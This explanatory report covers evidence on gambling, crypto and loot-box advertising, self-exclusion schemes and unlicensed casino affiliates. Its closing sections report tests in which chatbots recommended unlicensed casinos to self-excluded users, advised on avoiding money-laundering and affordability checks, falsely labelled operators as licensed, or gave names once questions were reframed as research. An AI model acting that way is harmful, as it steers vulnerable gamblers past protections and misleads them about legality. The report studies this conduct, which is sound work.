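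Heavy spending on adverts doesn't show that they increase gambling, although many people argue that companies wouldn't spend so much otherwise. In the same 2024 debate, the peer urged the House to follow the money. ADPH puts the industry's marketing spend in Britain at around £1 billion in 2014 and over £1.5 billion in 2017. But companies would also spend heavily if adverts only moved customers between them, as the industry says. Suppose two bookmakers share 1,000 customers who each lose £100 a year, so each company takes £50,000. One spends £10,000 on adverts and wins 200 customers from the other. It now takes £70,000, or £60,000 after paying for the adverts, and its rival takes £30,000. The rival then spends the same and wins its customers back. Both companies are now £10,000 worse off than at the start and customers gamble no more than before, but a company that stopped advertising alone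 would lose customers again.

Looking at people's total betting is a better way to settle the question. If adverts only moved customers between brands, a bettor's total would stay the same whether or not they saw any. In the World Cup study the men bet more often overall during ITV's matches, and in the Australian trial the people who kept receiving messages spent more. Both results are evidence that adverts do more than move customers between brands, but they don't show how much of the industry's advertising works by increasing demand. The balance may differ between a television advert for a well-known bookmaker and a text message with a free bet.

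The industry's argument is weakest for young people, because an 18-year-old who has never bet has no brand to switch from. If customers tend to stay with the first company they use, each company has a strong reason to reach them first. A new type of product, such as a contract on an election, also has to attract its first customers, although many of them may already bet on sports.

Switching can also cause harm even when total gambling stays the same. A person who has signed up to GamStop and moves from a licensed bookmaker to an unlicensed casino loses the protection of self-exclusion. The industry makes a similar point to defend its own adverts, arguing that a ban would leave only unlicensed operators advertising. *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call* (Bjoerck, 2026) lists the evidence on this risk among the disputed issues. Licensed adverts could well steer some people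 to safer sites, but they may also draw in people who would not otherwise have gambled, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords for the government in April 2024 that advertising had grown since 2005 without raising participation or the rate of problem gambling, which had stayed "broadly stable" (SBC News, 2024). That is evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Other changes may have reduced gambling at the same time, and total participation can stay level while people move from weekly lottery tickets to online slots. The official surveys have also changed, and comparing a figure from one survey with a figure from another can't reveal a trend. Waugh notes that an NHS survey for 2024 points to about 350,000 people with a gambling problem, against 1.4 million from the Gambling Commission's newer survey. He thinks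 the newer survey greatly overstates gambling, because its estimates for some activities are several times higher than companies' own records.

### What standard of proof is enough?

In 2026 a House of Lords committee reopened the question, following up the House's 2020 gambling inquiry. It asked witnesses how clear the evidence was that licensed operators' adverts increase gambling by adults, problem gambling among adults and gambling by under-18s. The questions appear in Bacta (2026), the reply from the amusement arcades' trade body. The witnesses included Raffaello Rossi, who researches gambling marketing at Bristol, as well as Waugh and the head of the industry's Betting and Gaming Council.

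*Gambling Harm* (House of Lords Liaison Committee, 2026) concludes that a ban on gambling advertising would lead to lower demand and participation "and therefore reduced levels of problem gambling". The evidence is better for the effect on demand and participation, and comes from the World Cup study and the trial. It is reasonable to infer that fewer people would then have a gambling problem, and the trial's result on short-term harms supports this, but no study has directly measured it across a whole country. The evidence on under-18s is the weakest, since it consists mostly of surveys and of experiments on what children like.

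Whether this evidence is enough to justify restricting adverts depends on what happens if it turns out to be wrong. In a debate in April 2026, one MP argued that demanding ever more evidence sets an "impossible standard", and said Britain had restricted tobacco and junk food adverts for children without waiting for overwhelming proof (Westminster Brief carries the speech). If adverts do cause harm, waiting lets that harm continue, including to children. But with restrictions, broadcasters and sports clubs would lose income, and licensed operators would find it harder to compete with unlicensed ones. A government that thinks these losses are small can act on weaker evidence than one that thinks they are large. The case for protecting children is easier to make, because hardly anyone defends a right to advertise gambling to a 12-year-old, and little would be lost by keeping adverts away from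 children if the adverts turned out to be harmless.

Weak figures don't help the case for a ban, and one of the best known is probably wrong. The claim that 60% of the industry's profits come from 5% of its customers, which the House of Lords used in its 2020 report, goes back to a study of 10,635 online gamblers by the accountancy firm PwC. Waugh traces what happened to it:

1. PwC deliberately recruited extra people with gambling problems, because it wanted to study their behaviour.
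2. The consultancy Landman Economics adjusted for this and attributed about 55% of the money staked online to the 26% of online gamblers who scored 1 or more on the problem gambling questionnaire.
3. The think tank ResPublica replaced the 26% with the share of such people in the whole population, including people who don't gamble. This turned "55% from 26%" into "60% from 5%".

Money staked also differs from profit, because bettors stake their winnings again. Using newer survey data, Waugh estimates that 18% of online gamblers account for 38% of stakes.

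Spending is still very concentrated. In a University of Liverpool study of betting accounts in 2018, the top 5% of accounts brought in 86% of online betting revenue. Waugh points out that spending an average of £83 a month was enough to put an account in that group, so many of those customers may have been able to afford it. But if marketing raises everyone's spending by the same percentage, most of the extra money will come from the heaviest spenders, some of whom can't stop.

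### What remains unknown about AI-made adverts

None of these studies looked specifically at AI-made adverts. The World Cup adverts date from 2022, before generative video was good enough for television. The Australian trial compared receiving messages with not receiving them, regardless of how the messages were written. The TikTok audit used AI to sort videos by who had paid for them and whether they carried a label, but not by whether they were AI-made. The British survey records where pupils saw adverts, but not whether the adverts were AI-made. Asking pupils this would not help much, because most adults in the Ipsos test of video adverts couldn't tell.

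Viewing time limits how many adverts anyone sees (about 22 a day for each account in the TikTok audit), so multiplying the measured effects by the growth in the number of adverts would be a mistake. AI would mainly change which adverts young people see. For example, more of them could be undisclosed posts from invented presenters, matched to a teenager's interests. The audit suggests that TikTok would deliver such posts to teenagers with those interests, but whether the posts would persuade them to gamble is unknown.

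Researchers could run a direct test on adults who already bet by randomly assigning a bookmaker's customers to receive either its standard messages or AI-written ones based on their own betting history, then comparing what they spend. The number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a difference one tenth as large as the one between messages and no messages would take about a hundred times as many participants as the 227 in the Australian trial, or nearly 23,000. A university would struggle to recruit that many bettors, but a large bookmaker could run the trial with a small part of its customer list.

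## How are crypto and loot boxes promoted, and where does AI enter?

Crypto tokens and loot boxes can appeal to the same young people as betting apps, but different companies sell them under different rules. Britain treats most crypto adverts as financial promotions. Most countries' laws treat a game that sells loot boxes like any other game.

### From a crypto advert to a loss

A lawful exchange such as Coinbase lets customers buy and sell crypto for ordinary money and charges a fee on each trade, so it earns more when they trade more, whichever way the price moves. It advertises much as a bookmaker does, with paid adverts, sponsorship and messages to existing customers. Customers lose money if the price falls or if they trade so often that the fees add up.

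Short-lived tokens work differently because their creators often profit directly from buyers' losses. Creating a token takes minutes and costs little. Suppose a creator makes 1.9 million tokens, keeps 900,000 and puts the other million into a trading pool with $10,000. Software sets the price by keeping the pool's dollars multiplied by its tokens constant, here at 10 billion, so the first buyers pay about one cent per token.

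An influencer then praises the token, and followers spend $90,000 on it. The pool now holds $100,000, so it can hold only 100,000 tokens, and the followers have the other 900,000. The price has risen a hundredfold to $1, and the followers' tokens appear to be worth $900,000. The creator then sells the 900,000 tokens kept back at the start and collects $90,000. The pool returns to a million tokens and $10,000, and the price to one cent. If all the followers then sold, they would get about $4,700 between them, a loss of 95%.

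Followers who sell before the creator does can profit, and their success stories help sell the next token. Real launches have fees and more sellers, but they can collapse just as fast. In February 2025 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, recommended a new token called $LIBRA on X. Its market value passed $4 billion within hours and collapsed the same night.

An outright fraud may involve no token. The victim sends money to a fake trading site, which displays invented profits and may allow a small withdrawal to build trust. When the victim tries to take out more, the site demands a "tax" or a further deposit, much like the fake casino apps described earlier.

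### What AI adds to crypto promotion

The clearest cases of AI in crypto promotion are frauds. In 2024, criminals took over YouTube channels and streamed deepfakes of Elon Musk promising to double any crypto that viewers sent him. Musk's real enthusiasm for crypto made the offer more believable. That October, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about $46 million. The gang used deepfakes to pose as attractive women, including on video calls, and steered men to a fake crypto platform.

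The case shows that AI removed one safeguard, since a video call used to be a decent way to check that a stranger was real. But AI does not account for the whole $46 million loss. The gang also needed the fake platform, staff to talk to the victims and a way to move the money, and similar scams made money before deepfakes were convincing.

Americans reported about $9.3 billion in crypto-related losses to the FBI for 2024, but that total covers every complaint involving crypto, however the victim was persuaded to pay. A separate total for AI would depend heavily on victims noticing it, and those who fall for a good deepfake may never find out it was fake. People who spot a fake often don't pay, so they have no loss to count. Automated chat is even harder to count, because a victim can't tell from a text message whether a person or a language model wrote it.

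There is little evidence that lawful crypto exchanges and influencer tokens are promoted with generative AI. A token launch relies on followers' trust, which a synthetic influencer lacks at the start. AI could more easily generate enthusiasm around a launch, for example by posting excited replies from hundreds of accounts, but nobody has measured how much of this activity is AI-generated or how many people buy because of it.

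### Casinos that take crypto

A crypto casino accepts deposits and pays winnings in crypto. Customers can deposit without a bank card, which bypasses the gambling blocks that many British banks offer. Many crypto casinos are licensed in small jurisdictions such as Curaçao but accept customers in countries where they have no licence.

Crypto casinos rely heavily on live streams. A streamer plays slots for hours while thousands of people watch, and a link beside the video leads to the casino, often with a bonus code that credits the streamer for each new customer. The casino may also supply the money the streamer bets. When it does, viewers see someone calmly lose $10,000 and bet again, without knowing that the loss cost the streamer nothing.

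In October 2022 the streaming service Twitch banned streams of several unlicensed casino sites, including Stake.com, one of the largest crypto casinos. Kick, a rival service backed by Stake's founders, launched soon afterwards and allowed gambling streams. Twitch's ban therefore moved some of the promotion to a service whose rules the casino's owners could influence.

Most of this promotion uses real people, such as the influencers Rainbet recruits. AI has appeared more often in the fake celebrity adverts and invented YouTube personas described earlier. AI-made casino streamers would be cheap to run around the clock, but there is no good evidence yet on how common they are or whether viewers would follow them.

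### The rules on crypto promotions

Since October 2023, British law has applied to companies anywhere in the world that promote crypto to people in Britain. With a few exceptions, these companies must be authorised or registered by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, or get an authorised firm to approve the advert. Breaking this rule is a crime that can carry a prison sentence. The adverts need a prominent risk warning, new customers must wait 24 hours before investing, and companies may not offer bonuses for joining or for referring a friend.

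These rules are in some ways stricter than those for gambling, since a licensed British bookmaker can still offer new customers a free bet. But they do little to stop promoters the FCA can't identify or reach.

In the best-known American case, Kim Kardashian promoted a token called EMAX to her Instagram followers in 2021 and labelled the post as an advert. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, charged her because she had not disclosed the $250,000 she received for it. In October 2022, without admitting or denying the findings, she agreed to pay $1.26 million and not to promote crypto securities for three years.

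That disclosure rule applies only to securities (investments such as shares). In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that, in their view, typical "meme coins", tokens that people buy as a joke or a fad, are not securities. The rule used against Kardashian therefore might not cover influencers who promote these tokens, even though they are among the most likely to collapse. General laws against fraud still apply.

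### How a loot box takes money

Players pay for loot boxes with real money or with virtual currency, such as gems or coins, that they have already bought. Some games, many of them from East Asia, use a version called "gacha", in which players pay for a random draw, sometimes without a box.

The price of a box can be a poor guide to the cost of the item a player wants. If a box costs £2 and has a 1% chance of containing a certain character, it takes 100 boxes on average, or £200, to get that character. But 37% of players will still not have it after 100 boxes (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and about one in twenty will not have it after 300, at a cost of £600. Some games guarantee the prize after a set number of attempts, which limits the worst cases. Players can't work out the likely cost without knowing the odds, and virtual currency makes it harder.

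Around 80% of the highest-earning mobile games in Western countries sell loot boxes or something similar, according to *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* (Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues, 2026). Some of these games have age ratings as low as four. The paper also covers social casino games, in which players pay to play imitation slots or poker but cannot cash out their winnings.

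*Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), a press release from the British culture department (DCMS), reports that 45% of nearly 2,500 children in a government-commissioned survey had spent money on loot boxes. The Gambling Commission's 2026 survey found that 22% of pupils had done so with their own money. That narrower measure may explain part of the gap, and the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of children. Virtual currency also makes spending harder to measure, because players may have earned or bought it. In the Gambling Commission's 2025 survey, 55% of the pupils who knew about in-game items had opened surprise boxes with in-game money.

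### Do loot boxes lead to gambling?

Studies consistently find that people who spend more on loot boxes have more symptoms of problem gambling. In 2022 the UK's *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes* reported an association between loot boxes and harm, but did not determine "whether there is a causative link". The law firm Wiggin's summary of the response notes emerging evidence that heavier spenders have more severe gambling problems, and a range of plausible explanations for this.

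Loot boxes may lead players towards gambling, or people with gambling problems may buy more loot boxes. A third factor, such as impulsiveness, could also lead people to both.

Xiao and colleagues cite research that followed young people over time and found that those who had bought loot boxes were more likely to gamble six months later, and spent more when they did. This makes it less likely that the whole link comes from gamblers who later take up loot boxes. But impulsiveness could still explain the link. Children can buy loot boxes years before they can legally open a betting account, so an impulsive child would usually buy loot boxes first even if they had no effect on later gambling.

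The same caution applies to skin betting. CMS's *Inside the Skins Gambling Surge* describes a British government review which found that people who bet skins tend to have used loot boxes first, and which suggests a possible gateway into gambling. But many players get their skins from loot boxes, so this order would be expected even if loot boxes did not lead people to gamble.

A ban could provide better evidence if researchers compared young people's gambling in a country that removed loot boxes with that in a similar country that kept them. Belgium's regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal gambling in 2018, but research found that 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there still sold loot boxes or were social casino games. Comparing Belgium with the Netherlands would therefore provide little evidence about the effects of loot boxes.

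If people with gambling problems buy more loot boxes, spending limits and clear odds would help them whether or not the boxes caused the problem. A child can also overspend on a game without ever placing a bet. The causal question matters most for the claim that banning loot box sales to children would lead to fewer adult gamblers.

### Do game adverts mention the loot boxes?

British advertising rules require adverts for games with loot boxes to disclose them. The European Commission interprets EU consumer law the same way, and South Korean law has a similar requirement. Leon Xiao, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong, has led several audits of whether companies comply. He and his co-authors take a list of games known to contain loot boxes, search Meta's public ad library for adverts for those games and check each advert for a disclosure.

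| Country | Sample | Adverts that disclosed loot boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, first audit | Adverts on Meta's platforms and TikTok, including 188 on Meta for 63 games | About 7% |
| Britain, second audit | Recent adverts on Meta, from a sample of 2,358 across Britain and South Korea | 8.4% |
| South Korea | Korean-language adverts from the same sample | 58.2% |
| Ireland | 1,417 adverts on Meta for 147 games | 11.4% |

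The first row comes from Xiao's *Illegal loot box advertising on social media?* (2025), and GamesIndustry.biz's *Study finds most social media ads ignore loot box label requirements* describes the Meta sample. *Widespread illegal video game advertising in the UK and South Korea* (Xiao, Deery and colleagues, 2025) covers the second British audit and the South Korean one.

The Irish audit, reported in Xiao and Khoo's *Misleading omissions of loot box presence disclosures* (2026), also checked whether a viewer could reasonably notice the disclosure. Of the 162 adverts that had one, 128 hid it in small or faint text, and one showed it to Irish users only in Korean. That left 34 fully compliant adverts, or 2.4% of the sample. The figure in the second British audit was also 2.4%. Only one of the 147 games, *Golf Clash*, had a clear disclosure in all ten of its collected adverts.

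Compliance was no better among popular adverts. Meta publishes the number of accounts that each advert reached in Ireland, and compliant adverts accounted for 1.1% of the total reach. Xiao and Khoo conclude that the problem goes well beyond a few bad companies, since large European firms such as Supercell, which makes *Clash Royale*, also broke the rules.

South Korea's much higher figure suggests that enforcement matters, since South Korea has strict penalties while Britain relies largely on the industry to regulate itself. The comparison is imperfect because a company that pays for a Korean-language advert may know the local market better than a foreign company that runs one advert worldwide. Even so, a gap of about 50 percentage points is hard to explain without the penalties.

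Apple's App Store has the same problem. 5Rights Foundation's *Research reveals “non-existent” enforcement of industry-led standards on loot boxes* reports on 81 games that sold loot boxes and were subject to the British industry's own principles. Only 19 disclosed the loot boxes on their store page, and seven consistently gave the odds.

Most of this evidence comes from one researcher, Xiao, and his collaborators, who argue for stronger enforcement. Xiao was also a paid consultant to the company that ran the British government's loot box research, so the two bodies of work are not fully independent. But the adverts are in a public advert library, so anyone can repeat the counts. The audits cover only paid adverts and miss videos of streamers opening boxes, which may do more to make the boxes look exciting.

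### Who sees adverts for an illegal product?

A company that advertises a game with paid loot boxes in Belgium may be promoting illegal gambling, which is more serious than omitting a label. For the Belgian audit, Xiao and colleagues searched for 372 games between October 2024 and February 2025 and found that 172 had advertised there. They collected up to ten recent adverts per game. The 1,574 adverts had a combined reach of more than 4.5 million, which counts an account once for each advert it was shown. One advert for a Harry Potter puzzle game reached nearly 400,000 accounts, equal to 3.4% of Belgium's population.

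Belgians must be 21 to gamble online, but 72.5% of the adverts had age settings that allowed Meta to show them to younger people. Meta reports reach only for broad age bands, so the researchers estimated how many under-21s saw them. The adverts with those settings reached 1.27 million accounts in the 18-to-24 band. Three of the band's seven years are under 21, and three-sevenths of the accounts is about 544,000. The estimate assumes that 18-year-olds saw the adverts as often as 24-year-olds, which may not be true.

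The ten games with the widest reach had a combined recorded audience of about 3.1 million accounts, only 16 of which were registered to people aged 13 to 17. Xiao and colleagues don't trust that number because many children use accounts with a false adult age. False ages also weaken TikTok's protections.

The audit also shows how much Meta's software influences who sees an advert. Adverts for the puzzle game *Gossip Harbor* reached 8.9 times as many women as men, and those for *The Elder Scrolls Online* reached 15.3 times as many men as women, though neither company had asked for a particular gender. If the software can find a puzzle game's likely players this precisely, it could also find people who spend heavily on loot boxes. The audit couldn't test this because the library doesn't record spending.

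Very few companies seemed to avoid Belgium on purpose. Of the 174 games that advertised in the Netherlands, all but four also advertised in Belgium, and only one of those four had specifically excluded it. Excluding a country takes a few clicks in Meta's advertising tools, so the researchers suggest that the Belgian regulator send companies a guide with screenshots. They also suggest that it notify Meta about specific adverts, because a platform that knows about illegal content has a weaker excuse for leaving it up.

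### Laws on selling loot boxes to minors

Most countries don't treat loot boxes as gambling, because the games' rules don't let players exchange the prizes for money. As of December 2026, protections for minors range from guidance for parents to a full ban.

Britain relies on the games industry to regulate loot boxes itself. The government decided in 2022 that loot boxes fall outside the Gambling Act 2005, and the industry published its own guidance in 2023. On 4 December 2026, DCMS published research finding that this guidance had not been fully effective. A third of parents lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes, which weakens any system that relies on their permission. The government has set out a plan for better age checks, clearer information, greater awareness of the risks, and monitoring. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the industry's response is due in late January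 2027 and that ministers will consider a law if progress is too slow.

Since June 2026 PEGI, the age-rating system used in Britain and much of Europe, has rated games that sell paid random items at least 16. The football game *EA Sports FC*, which sells random packs of players, used to be rated 3. Parents now get a much clearer warning, but the rating on its own doesn't stop a 12-year-old from buying packs in a game already on the family console.

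On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban the sale of loot boxes to under-18s. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), games would have to disclose the odds and let every player, including adults, switch loot boxes off. Virtual currency would stay off for minors unless a parent approved it. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

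The ban would cover games directed at minors, and players whom the company knows "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. According to Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, the industry reads the draft as treating every game rated below 18 as directed at minors. If that reading is right, Petrov notes, a game rated PEGI 16 because it sells loot boxes would no longer be allowed to sell them. Companies that wanted to keep selling them would need an 18 rating, which many of their teenage players would presumably ignore.

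Industry groups called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". The German games association also objects that it treats a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. That complaint is reasonable for some of the other restrictions, such as the one on paying to progress faster, but weaker for loot boxes because most countries don't let 17-year-olds bet either.

Belgium already bans paid loot boxes, but its regulator lacks the resources to remove them. A court in Antwerp confirmed in January 2025 that they are illegal gambling. At least 13.3% of Flemish teenagers who open paid loot boxes admit to getting round the restrictions. Brazil restricts loot boxes under its new online child protection law, ECA Digital. In October 2026, a preliminary government survey found six major titles, including *Call of Duty* and *Genshin Impact*, that did not verify players' ages, according to *Governo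 quer aperto na fiscalização sobre jogos com loot boxes* (Correia, 2026).

If the EU enforces its ban and Britain keeps relying on the industry, researchers could make the comparison they couldn't make in Belgium. They would need to start measuring young people's gambling in both places before the ban takes effect.

### How much AI is there in game adverts?

There is almost no published evidence on generative AI in loot box marketing. The Irish audit checked the pictures and text in each advert only for disclosures. The Belgian audit did not analyse the pictures, so it can't show how many adverts featured the loot boxes or how many were AI-made.

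Game companies have good reasons to use generative AI, since mobile games depend on a constant supply of cheap, short adverts. If a company generates a hundred adverts from a template with no disclosure, it breaks the rule a hundred times, but adding a clear label to the template would fix them all. The low disclosure rates probably have little to do with the cost of making adverts, since adding a line of readable text was already cheap before generative AI and most companies didn't do it.

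## How do chatbots and affiliate sites lead self-excluded gamblers back?

Most of the promotion described so far reaches people who didn't ask for it, but a self-excluded gambler who relapses may start by asking a search engine or a chatbot a question. Self-exclusion stops licensed operators from taking that person's bets, but it doesn't affect what the search engine or chatbot shows them.

### What GamStop covers

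UK residents can join GamStop's online scheme for free, and one registration bars them from every licensed online gambling site. They can exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years, and can have the five-year exclusion renew automatically, according to Lottery Daily's *Gamstop hits all targets since inception as charity prepares for new chapter* (2025).

Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people on its register in July 2026, about 1.1% of British adults. Registrations in the first half of the year were 16% higher than a year earlier, and 26% higher among under-25s. That could mean more people are in trouble, or more of those in trouble have heard of the scheme. The 1.3 million adults who score 8 or more on the problem gambling questionnaire are more than twice the number on the register.

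More than half of the people on Gamstop's self-exclusion register chose five years, but 38% of younger users chose six months. Gamstop thinks younger users choose the shorter period to keep their gambling under control before it gets worse. But six months may be too short for someone with a serious problem. During the 2026 World Cup, registrations usually fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, particularly on the next working day. Many people probably sign up while they regret losing money, and the wish to bet can return long before the exclusion ends.

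The online scheme doesn't cover physical premises. Betting shops have a separate scheme, which according to Retail Times covers just over 9,000 people and about 6,000 shops. The Gambling Commission lists others for casinos, arcades and bingo halls. None of these schemes covers loot boxes or crypto trading.

Unlicensed operators are outside GamStop because only operators with a British licence have to check its register. GamStop couldn't safely give them access anyway, since a list of people who struggle to stop gambling would be valuable for marketing. According to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*, GamStop estimates that about 8% of people on its register have gambled on unlicensed platforms. That would be about 49,000 people on today's register. The true number may be higher, because people have reasons to hide a relapse, but the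 estimate suggests that most people on the register stay away from these sites.

### How affiliates find people on the register

An affiliate can reach self-excluded gamblers without the profiling that advertising platforms need to guess who might gamble. It can publish a page for people looking for casinos outside GamStop, who can be identified by their searches. *Gambling Commission: Access Friction Pushes Players To Illegal Sites* (2026) describes Gambling Commission research in which such searches were a key driver of illegal site use, as was wariness of data checks. Some of the people searching may therefore never have self-excluded and just don't want an operator to examine their finances.

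Racing Post's *False addresses, fake reviews and media sabotage* describes tens of websites its reporters found promoting black-market betting as outside GamStop. Operators and affiliates had hijacked domains, invented reviews and approached magazines and fanzines. Hijacked domains are useful because readers and search engines may still trust them for their earlier content.

Some affiliates use the reputations of gambling-harm researchers. In November 2026 the Guardian found 28 promotional sites that used the names and photographs of at least six British academics in the field, according to *Casino Sites Hijack Gambling Harm Experts' Identities* (2026). A reader who checks one of the names will find a real professor with a record of warning about gambling.

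Search suggestions can also lead people to these pages. SoloAzar's *KVA warns Google search suggestions may direct Dutch users to illegal online* reports a warning from Keurmerk Verantwoorde Affiliates (KVA), a Dutch body that certifies affiliates, that unlicensed operators could manipulate Google's autocomplete. KVA's examples included suggested searches for casinos outside Cruks, the Dutch self-exclusion register. In its spring market report, *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026), the Dutch regulator said it suspected manipulation of the search volumes for three operators. If so, someone who starts typing a general question about casinos could be offered an unlicensed one.

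KVA opened accounts on six unlicensed sites that it had reached through illegal affiliates or ordinary searches, and found that some passed players' personal data to outside sites (Focus Gaming News' *Study warns unlicensed gambling operators share personal data*). A self-excluded person who signs up once may therefore keep receiving offers from companies they have never heard of.

### The MyStake case

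MyStake is an online casino with no British licence. Investigate Europe's *European gambling group linked to unlicensed online casinos in the UK* (2026), a joint investigation with the Guardian, connects it and seven other sites to Upgaming, a Swiss-Georgian company that makes casino software. Together the sites averaged 2.3 million visitors a month from the UK between November 2025 and January 2026, though many of those visitors may never have placed a bet.

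Santeda International runs most of the eight casinos under a licence from Curaçao. The reporters also found promotional websites aimed at people on GamStop, whose registration records pointed to Upgaming. Upgaming denies owning the casinos or the promotional sites, and says anyone could have used its details without its knowledge. It says Santeda was only a customer and that it has ended the partnership.

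In May 2025 the press-release service GlobeNewswire also distributed an advert that presented MyStake as a casino outside GamStop for British players, and Google News indexed it alongside ordinary news, according to SBC News' *UKGC responds to ‘shameless’ no-GamStop casino ad run via global PR wire* (2025).

The Christian Institute's *Illegal gambling sites targeting people trying to quit* describes MyStake's chief executive as an AI-generated fake. Articles online present the casino's owner as Andres Markou, an award-winning businessman, and show him with the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldinho. Analysis by the Guardian and the detection company Reality Defender found the pictures "highly likely" to be AI-generated or manipulated. A source close to Ronaldinho said the meeting never happened, and the reporters found no other trace of Markou online. Markou is probably invented, but the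 same evidence would fit doctored pictures of a real person.

The articles also claimed that MyStake sponsored the football club Leeds United, which the club denies. Anyone could make up a sponsorship before generative AI, but AI makes it easier to add a photograph, which readers may take as proof.

A British woman in her fifties, whom the reporters call Margaret, joined GamStop because she feared she was becoming addicted. She later looked for a way round it and found another of the eight casinos. She deposited about £29,000, won £15,000 and withdrew about £6,000. When she tried to withdraw the rest, the casino kept asking for new checks. She gave up waiting, gambled the money and lost it, which left her about £23,000 down. She had found the casino through a search engine, so people on GamStop could find these sites without a chatbot.

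### What chatbots recommended in March 2026

In early 2026 the journalism organisation Investigate Europe spent two weeks testing Meta AI, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Le Chat in ten European countries. Reporters asked each chatbot, in the national language, for sites such as the casinos with the biggest bonuses and those that don't ask for proof of age. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports that three quarters of the replies recommended gambling sites with no licence in Europe. Regulators had blacklisted or fined dozens of these sites.

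All seven chatbots named sites when reporters asked for casinos outside GamStop. Grok, Meta AI and Gemini recommended unlicensed operators in every country when asked for sites outside the national self-exclusion scheme or without identity checks. Of the seven, Claude was the most likely to avoid naming any unlicensed operator.

Several of the questions asked for features that licensed casinos can't offer, so three quarters isn't the general rate at which chatbots recommend unlicensed casinos. It is a better guide to what a self-excluded person would see, since that person would ask similar questions. Chatbots also recommended unlicensed casinos in response to some ordinary requests. In Greece, ChatGPT answered a question about good bonuses and fast payouts with ten casinos, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist.

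The website AlienWP reports that unlicensed casinos appeared in 27 of 30 replies from Meta AI, 26 from Gemini and 22 from ChatGPT. Investigate Europe's own article doesn't contain these counts, so they are unconfirmed, although they are arithmetically possible. Thirty questions to each of seven chatbots would produce 210 replies, and three quarters of those is about 158. The three chatbots would account for 75 of the 158, which leaves about 83 of the other four chatbots' 120 replies, or 69%.

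In a narrower test, described in eWEEK's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026), the Guardian asked Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini six questions about unlicensed casinos in Britain. All five recommended illegal operators, and some gave advice on avoiding the checks that flag money laundering or gambling beyond a person's means. Only two mentioned support services for gambling addiction. Meta AI described GamStop's restrictions as "a real pain".

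### What happened six months later

KVA tested ten assistants in August and September 2026, adding DeepSeek, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode to the original seven. *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026) reports that the law firm XY Legal Solutions, which set up KVA, ran the test. Researchers asked three series of three questions in Dutch. *Onderzoek KVA* (Noeken, 2026) describes a neutral series, which began by asking for the best online casinos in the Netherlands, and a leading series about casinos outside Cruks. The third series presented the questions as research.

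All ten chatbots named at least one unlicensed operator, eight in reply to the neutral or leading questions. Four did so after a single question (Walsh, 2026, *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved*). Five, including Claude, refused the first two research questions and then supplied names on the third. This is consistent with Claude's better result in March, because a chatbot can refuse more often than its rivals and still supply names when the user persists. The two tests used different questions, so they can't show whether any model had improved.

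Copilot, Gemini and Le Chat presented some unlicensed operators as legal. Copilot listed 50 "legal" casinos, some of them unlicensed, and said all were connected to Cruks. A customer who trusted that list could later sign up to Cruks, expecting it to close every account, and find one still open.

KVA describes its sample as indicative, since answers change depending on when a question is asked and with each model update. It also has an interest in the result, because the affiliates it certifies lose visitors when people ask a chatbot instead. But the regulator's licence register is public, so anyone can check which operators were unlicensed.

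### Why would a chatbot recommend these sites?

The most likely explanation is that chatbots repeat the content of promotional pages, which could reach them through training or live search. In training, a language model learns which words tend to follow which in an enormous collection of text. If most pages about casinos outside GamStop are adverts, the model learns to describe those casinos in the language of adverts. With live search, the assistant looks up web pages after it receives the question and builds its answer from them. If affiliates hold the top results, their lists can end up in the answer even if the model never saw them in training.

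Paulo Dimas, who runs the Portuguese research organisation Center for Responsible AI, favours the training explanation. He told Investigate Europe that illegal operators fill the web with "billions of pages", a figure he gave no evidence for, and that models learn their marketing language "as a primary dialect". The wording of the answers fits this explanation. Gemini's German replies claimed that casinos outside the national scheme "offer more freedom", as an affiliate's page might. But the same wording could come from live search.

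The evidence for live search is better in some cases. Microsoft says that Copilot uses information from various websites. In a test early in 2026, Gemini's Polish answer called casinos without verification "a popular trend in 2026". That trend could hardly have been in its training data, so the phrase may have come from a recent web page. Gemini may instead have added the current date to an older claim.

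Some bad answers need neither explanation. If someone asks for ten casinos outside GamStop, a chatbot could compile that list of unlicensed operators from a regulator's blacklist without drawing on adverts. Promotional pages better explain why chatbots praise these casinos than how they find the names. They also help explain why ChatGPT recommended blacklisted casinos in Greece to someone who had only asked for good bonuses.

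The differences between chatbots suggest that their makers' choices matter too. The companies all train on much of the same public web, yet Claude avoided naming unlicensed operators more often than the others. This may be because it was trained to refuse, or because it searches the web less often. Neither investigation compared the same chatbot with live search on and off, which would help separate these causes.

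Affiliates may now also be writing pages specifically for chatbots to find, and may be using generative AI to produce them in bulk. Both practices would be cheap and profitable, but this is conjecture, and nobody has measured how common either is.

### Were the answers just factual information?

OpenAI told Investigate Europe that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that it had done so here, giving "factual information and lawful alternatives" instead. The published examples don't fit this account well. In Britain, ChatGPT did not refuse but listed casinos outside GamStop, with a warning to players to do their own safety checks. In Greece, the ten casinos it recommended were not lawful alternatives. OpenAI may have been referring to other replies.

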